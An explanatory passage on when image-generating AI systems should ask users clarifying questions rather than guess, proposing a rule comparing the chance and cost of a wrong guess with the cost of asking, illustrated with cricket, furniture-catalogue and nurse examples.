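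The case for sensible defaults is that people ask for images because they don't want to specify everything. In Pranav M R and colleagues' experiment, participants could answer up to 15 questions per round but typically stopped after three. A generator can also produce a picture in seconds. When someone can see at once what to correct, as when she wanted an insect and got a cricket batsman, showing her a picture is often the quickest way to find out what she meant.

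*SIDiffAgent* (Garg, Singh and Nayak, 2026) describes a system that always guesses the details a prompt leaves out. The vaguer the prompt, the more it invents, so it adds many details to "a cat" but few to "a Persian cat sitting on a red sofa in a living room". This is reasonable when the user has no strong preferences, but a short prompt doesn't always mean that. Someone who types "a logo for my bakery" may care a great deal about the result.

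It makes more sense to consider what a wrong guess would cost. Like Wen and colleagues, Pranav M R and colleagues value a question by how much its answer should improve the result. If the answer would settle the matter, this leads to a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. The system should ask if:

p × L > c

Suppose a question takes the user 5 seconds to answer. If there is a 40% chance that the system has misunderstood "cricket", and she would need 30 seconds to notice and get a new picture, she would lose an average of 12 seconds if the system guessed. That is more than the question would take, so the system should ask. The system may be even less likely to guess her favourite wood for the breakfast table, but it shouldn't ask if the wrong wood would bother her only as much as losing 2 seconds. For the furniture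 catalogue, the wrong table could mean reprinting thousands of copies, so the system should ask even if it is 99% sure. These numbers are invented, and a real system would have to estimate them, but even rough estimates would stop it from treating the wood the same way for the breakfast table and the catalogue.

The rule also explains why faster generators should ask fewer questions. Being able to replace a picture quickly reduces L, as long as the user can see the mistake. The teacher wouldn't notice anything wrong with the horns, so L stays high for her however fast the generator is. A user who has no preference yet may just invent one if asked, so it is better to show her two pictures.

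However, the rule includes only the effects on the person requesting the image. If someone wants a picture of a nurse and doesn't mind whether it shows a man or a woman, L is zero, so under the rule the system should never ask which to show. A fixed default of showing women would still leave out male nurses, but developers can include them by varying the default, without asking every user.
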